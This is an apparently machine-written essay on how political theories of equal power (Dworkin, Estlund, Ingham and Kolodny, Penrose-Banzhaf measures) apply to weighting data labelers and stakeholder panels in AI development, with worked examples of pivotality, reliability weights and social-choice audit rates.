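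But a patient who asks about taking a double dose mainly needs a correct answer, and an equal share of power over the answer doesn't make up for getting a wrong one. The philosopher David Estlund takes this challenge seriously in his work on epistocracy, or rule by the wise, where he considers how the prospect of better decisions affects a right to equal power. *One Person, at Least One Vote?* argues that giving some people extra votes would not be fundamentally unjust under John Rawls's theory of justice, although people might resist it or abuse it. The risk of abuse seems serious here, since a developer that chooses the wise can choose people who agree with it.

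*Authority, Equality and Democracy* argues that good government alone cannot justify democracy. Fairness is also part of what makes an authority legitimate, and in politics it requires an equal distribution of power. This does not settle which voting rule to use. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, describes lottery voting, in which everyone votes and one randomly drawn ballot decides the outcome. With 1,001 voters, each has a 1 in 1,001 chance of deciding, however the others vote. Under majority rule, that chance depends heavily on how the others tend to vote. The lottery is equal and arguably fair, but a view held by only one voter would win, on average, once in 1,001 draws.

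Unequal power may instead be acceptable if people can justify it to one another. According to *Power and Equality*, the ideal of equal status requires only that the justification be compatible with people's basic moral equality. In *Representative Democracy and Social Equality*, Ingham points out that representative democracies concentrate power in elected officials, and that this doesn't make them less democratic. In Ingham's view, the problem is arbitrary power, which lets some people decide according to their idiosyncratic preferences.

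OpenAI gave reasons for overruling the people it consulted on tailored political content. A developer that does this could test whether its stated reasons drive its decisions by giving a second review team the same responses and written criteria. If the second team often decided differently, the staff's own preferences probably had a large influence on the original decisions. But agreement would not show that the criteria were good, and a company can usually find a respectable reason for what it already wanted to do.

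### Impact and influence

Anyone who favors equal power also has to decide what kind of power to equalize. In *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution* (1990), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defines a person's impact as the difference they can make alone, by choosing one option over another. Their influence also includes the difference they can make by leading others to choose as they do. The chance of being pivotal is a measure of impact.

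Dworkin rejects both as ideals of equality. Equal impact among citizens is too weak, because a government can censor someone's opinions without affecting their vote. Equal impact between citizens and officials is impossible, because representative government gives officials more impact by design.

Equal influence would be possible if officials always did what most of their constituents wanted, because an official's own opinion would then carry no more weight than anyone else's. But Dworkin thinks people want officials to lead on some questions. He also thinks it would be a mistake to treat a citizen's greater influence as a defect when it comes from study, experience or an admirable life. People who object to a Rockefeller's political influence can object to the unjust distribution of wealth behind it without wanting everyone's influence to be equal.

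The same distinction applies to labelers. If one labeler explains a hard case well in a shared chat room and 20 others change their labels, her influence is far greater than her impact. The developer has little reason to prevent this, but it would have a reason if the others had changed their labels because she could get them fired.

Instead of equal power, Dworkin proposes that every citizen must be able to make a difference, and that no rule may limit that difference because of assumptions about a person's worth or talent. Decisions must also show equal concern for everyone's interests. These requirements allow some unequal voting rules, such as extra voting power for a group with special needs.

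Dworkin also doubts that majorities have any general claim to be right. If a town can build either a baseball stadium or an ice rink, the better choice may depend on which one more people would use, and a vote is a good way to find that out. But the number of people who support capital punishment is no evidence that it is right. A vote is probably also a reasonable way to choose a chatbot's tone, but it is clearly not a way to find out whether a double dose is safe.

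### Winning without power

Someone can often get the outcome they want and still have little power. *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?* (Ingham and Kolodny, 2023) gives an example with five voters who decide by majority. Sometimes voters 1, 2 and 3 outvote voters 4 and 5. The rest of the time, the other four outvote voter 1. If the first pattern occurs 20% of the time, the results are as follows:

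| Voter | Gets the outcome they voted for | Is pivotal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of the time | 20% of the time |
| 2 and 3 | 100% | 20% |
| 4 and 5 | 80% | 0% |

Voter 5 succeeds four times as often as voter 1 but never makes a difference. Ingham and Kolodny calculate that if the first pattern occurs more than 3 times in 23, voter 1 has more power than voter 5, even when redundant votes for the winning side earn partial credit.

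The calculation changes one vote and keeps everything before it fixed. Ingham and Kolodny show why this matters with the example of Jones, who prays for rain only on mornings when the forecast predicts it. Rain usually follows his prayers, but it would have come anyway. If an analyst imagined Jones not praying and also changed the forecast, his prayers would seem to bring the rain. An analyst who imagines a labeler choosing differently should likewise keep the firm's guideline fixed, or the labeler will get credit for the guideline's effect.

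Success matters too, even though it isn't power. Members of a permanent minority can have the same zero chance of being pivotal as everyone else, so their complaint must be about something else, such as how they are treated under the winning policies or the majority's power as a group.

### What the labeler is there to do

A labeler's role may be to extend the designers' judgments, to supply evidence or to exercise authority. Coyne argues that a developer should select, instruct and check labelers differently for each role. The roles also imply different standards for how much power a labeler should have.

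If labelers are there to extend the designers' judgments, the designers have no reason to accept a label they disagree with. A labeler who changes the result from what the designers would have chosen has caused an error. Adding labelers can make the result more accurate while making each labeler less likely to be pivotal. Suppose each labeler independently matches the designers' view 75% of the time. With three labelers, the majority matches it 84% of the time, and each labeler is pivotal on 37.5% of questions. With nine, the majority matches it 95% of the time, and each labeler is pivotal on 8.7%.

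If labelers supply evidence about a fact, their power should depend on how reliable they are. Suppose a pharmacist judges dosage questions correctly 90% of the time and two other labelers do so 60% of the time, all independently. A majority vote is right 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to follow the pharmacist alone. When "safe" and "unsafe" are equally likely in advance, the best weight for someone who is right with probability p is proportional to

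ln(p / (1 − p)).

This gives the pharmacist a weight of 2.20 and each of the others 0.41. The others can never outvote the pharmacist, so they have no power. If everyone had equal power, patients would get 11 fewer correct answers in every 100.

Labelers' answers can also be evidence of what a community thinks, for example about whether a word is offensive. Coyne recommends asking a representative group and recording the share who hold each view, since a majority verdict would hide the disagreement the developer wants to measure. Everyone should count equally, as in an opinion poll, but nobody should count for much, because a sample is too small if one respondent can noticeably change the result.

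The case for equality among labelers is strongest when they have authority. Their decisions then give the developer a reason to act whether or not it agrees, as a small legislature's would. Their standing comes from who they are, not from how often they are right, so a better record on factual questions is no reason to give one labeler more votes. Coyne doubts that a single labeler could have such authority. It belongs to a random or representative group, and the developer probably has to consent to it.

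A developer contradicts itself if it grants this authority and then removes members for disagreeing with its staff. Coyne warns that a company could claim public backing for its choices while keeping control, and so appear to shed responsibility for any harm. An analyst could check such a claim by finding questions where the group and the staff disagreed, reversing the group's labels on those questions and retraining the model. If the model's behavior stayed the same, the group had little authority in practice.

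Coyne argues for leaving some decisions with the company, because developers have a legitimate interest in how their products speak and someone should remain clearly responsible when a model causes harm. On this account, designers should mostly decide style, while medical accuracy requires evidence and contested political questions require authority. Coyne recommends collecting labels separately for each kind of question. The same labeler could then have no independent say over a chatbot's tone, a say over its medical facts that depends on expertise, and an equal vote on how it handles politics.

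### Turning principles into rates

Whatever standard a developer chooses, it needs a way to check the finished system. Bachmann and colleagues suggest treating a deployed AI system as a social choice function, a rule that turns people's preferences into a decision:

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y.

Here X is a user's request, P₁ to Pₙ are the stated preferences of n stakeholders, and Y is the system's answer. The stakeholders can include the general public but not the developer, which chooses f.

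Social choice theorists judge such rules by formal requirements. One of these, anonymity, requires that the answer stay the same if two people swap preferences. Bachmann and colleagues point out that a system can meet this requirement by ignoring everyone. They also question whether anonymity is always desirable, since an AI system may affect some people much more than others.

A rule can also fail anonymity and still give everyone equal power. Suppose nine people sit on three panels of three, each panel takes a majority vote, and the majority of panels decides. "Yes" can win with four votes if two panels each support it by 2 to 1. If a yes voter on one of those panels swaps places with a no voter on the third panel, "no" wins. Yet everyone has a Penrose-Banzhaf power of 1/4. *Equitable Voting Rules* discusses rules like this one and proposes a weaker requirement that they can meet, which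 is that any two voters have equivalent roles.

Participation is the requirement that nobody should get a worse answer, by their own standards, because they stated their preferences. For every person i,

f(X, everyone's preferences) must be at least as good for i as f(X, everyone's preferences except i's).

Some ordinary voting rules violate the participation requirement, so a person can get a better result by not voting. Because AI systems are too complex for perfect guarantees, Bachmann and colleagues propose counting how often each requirement holds. For anonymity, an analyst could swap two people's preferences at a time and record how often the answer stays the same. For participation, the analyst would leave out one person at a time.

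Suppose 100 people state their preferences and the analyst tests 200 requests, which makes 20,000 comparisons. Including a person's preferences changes nothing in 19,000 of them, improves the answer for that person in 700 and worsens it in 300. The participation rate is 98.5%, but a system that ignored everyone would have a rate of 100%. People's input has an effect in only 5% of the comparisons, and 30% of those effects make the answer worse for the person whose preferences were included.

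Unanimity is a further requirement, and it is harder to meet by ignoring people. If everyone prefers one available answer to another, the system should not give the worse one. An analyst can look for violations by sampling alternative answers, but will find them only if the sample includes answers everyone prefers. Bachmann and colleagues consider it more practical to compare the system's answer with the one it gives when it receives no preferences. A system that ignores everyone also passes this easier test, because both answers are the same.

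A chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the analyst should also rerun requests without changing anyone's preferences. This shows how many of the apparent effects are due to chance.

### People whom models predict badly

Equal treatment is harder to check when a model votes on someone's behalf, as in the food-donation system, because the model may misjudge what that person wants. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues tested 15 algorithms that predict how individual labelers will rate a text in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026). They used 46 English datasets on subjects such as hate speech, politeness and humor. For each labeler, they calculated how often others rated the same texts differently.

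The algorithms were worse at predicting labelers who disagreed more with others. With ratings scaled from 0 to 1, the squared error was 0.025 higher for each additional standard deviation of disagreement. On a 100-point scale, this would raise a typical error of 30 points to about 34. The number of labels a person had supplied made no significant difference.

These results are correlational. Lowmanstone and colleagues did not remove anyone's labels to see whether the predictions got worse, so supplying more labels might still help a particular person. Careless labelers may also account for part of the pattern, since people who click at random disagree with others and are impossible to predict well.

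Still, even a moderate difference in accuracy can make equal votes very unequal in practice. The fitted models in the food-donation project matched between 56% and 94% of their participants' choices. Suppose the worst and best of these models have one vote each, and their errors are equally likely in either direction. If a model is right with probability q, the link between the person's view and the outcome is 2q − 1 times as strong as if the person had voted directly. That factor is 0.12 for the worst model and 0.88 for the best, a sevenfold difference.

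### Equal shares of almost nothing

An analyst has to report how much power people have as well as how evenly it is spread, because people can have equal power and still have little or none. Dworkin observes that ordinary citizens of a totalitarian dictatorship have equal political power because none of them has any. A developer that ignores all its users treats them equally in the same sense.

The table compares five arrangements for a panel of 1,001 people who vote by coin flip. In the fifth, the 500 members who take prescription medicine each get two votes on medical questions, because the rules affect them more.

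| Arrangement | Least powerful member | Most powerful member |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ignores the panel | 0 | 0 |
| The developer accepts a tenth of narrow results | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Binding lottery vote | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Binding majority vote | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Binding majority vote, with two votes for 500 members | 0.016 | 0.032 |

Even the least powerful member in the last arrangement has more than six times as much power as anyone whose panel the developer usually overrules, so it would be strange to prefer equal power on such a panel. Someone who cared only about equality among the members would have that preference, ranking the first four arrangements equally and the last one below them. The members with one vote in the last arrangement may still have a complaint, since their power would rise from 0.016 to 0.025 if everyone had one vote. Whether the complaint succeeds depends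 on whether being more affected justifies a second vote.

A fixed minimum for everyone's power would not work well, because individual power falls as more people take part. In a binding majority vote among 100 million users, each would have a power of only 0.00008 even if everyone voted by coin flip. A more useful benchmark is the power each person would have if the same people held a binding vote on the same question. Each member of the panel whose narrow results the developer usually rejects has a power of 0.0025, a tenth of that benchmark. The members have equal power, but the developer has kept most of the control.
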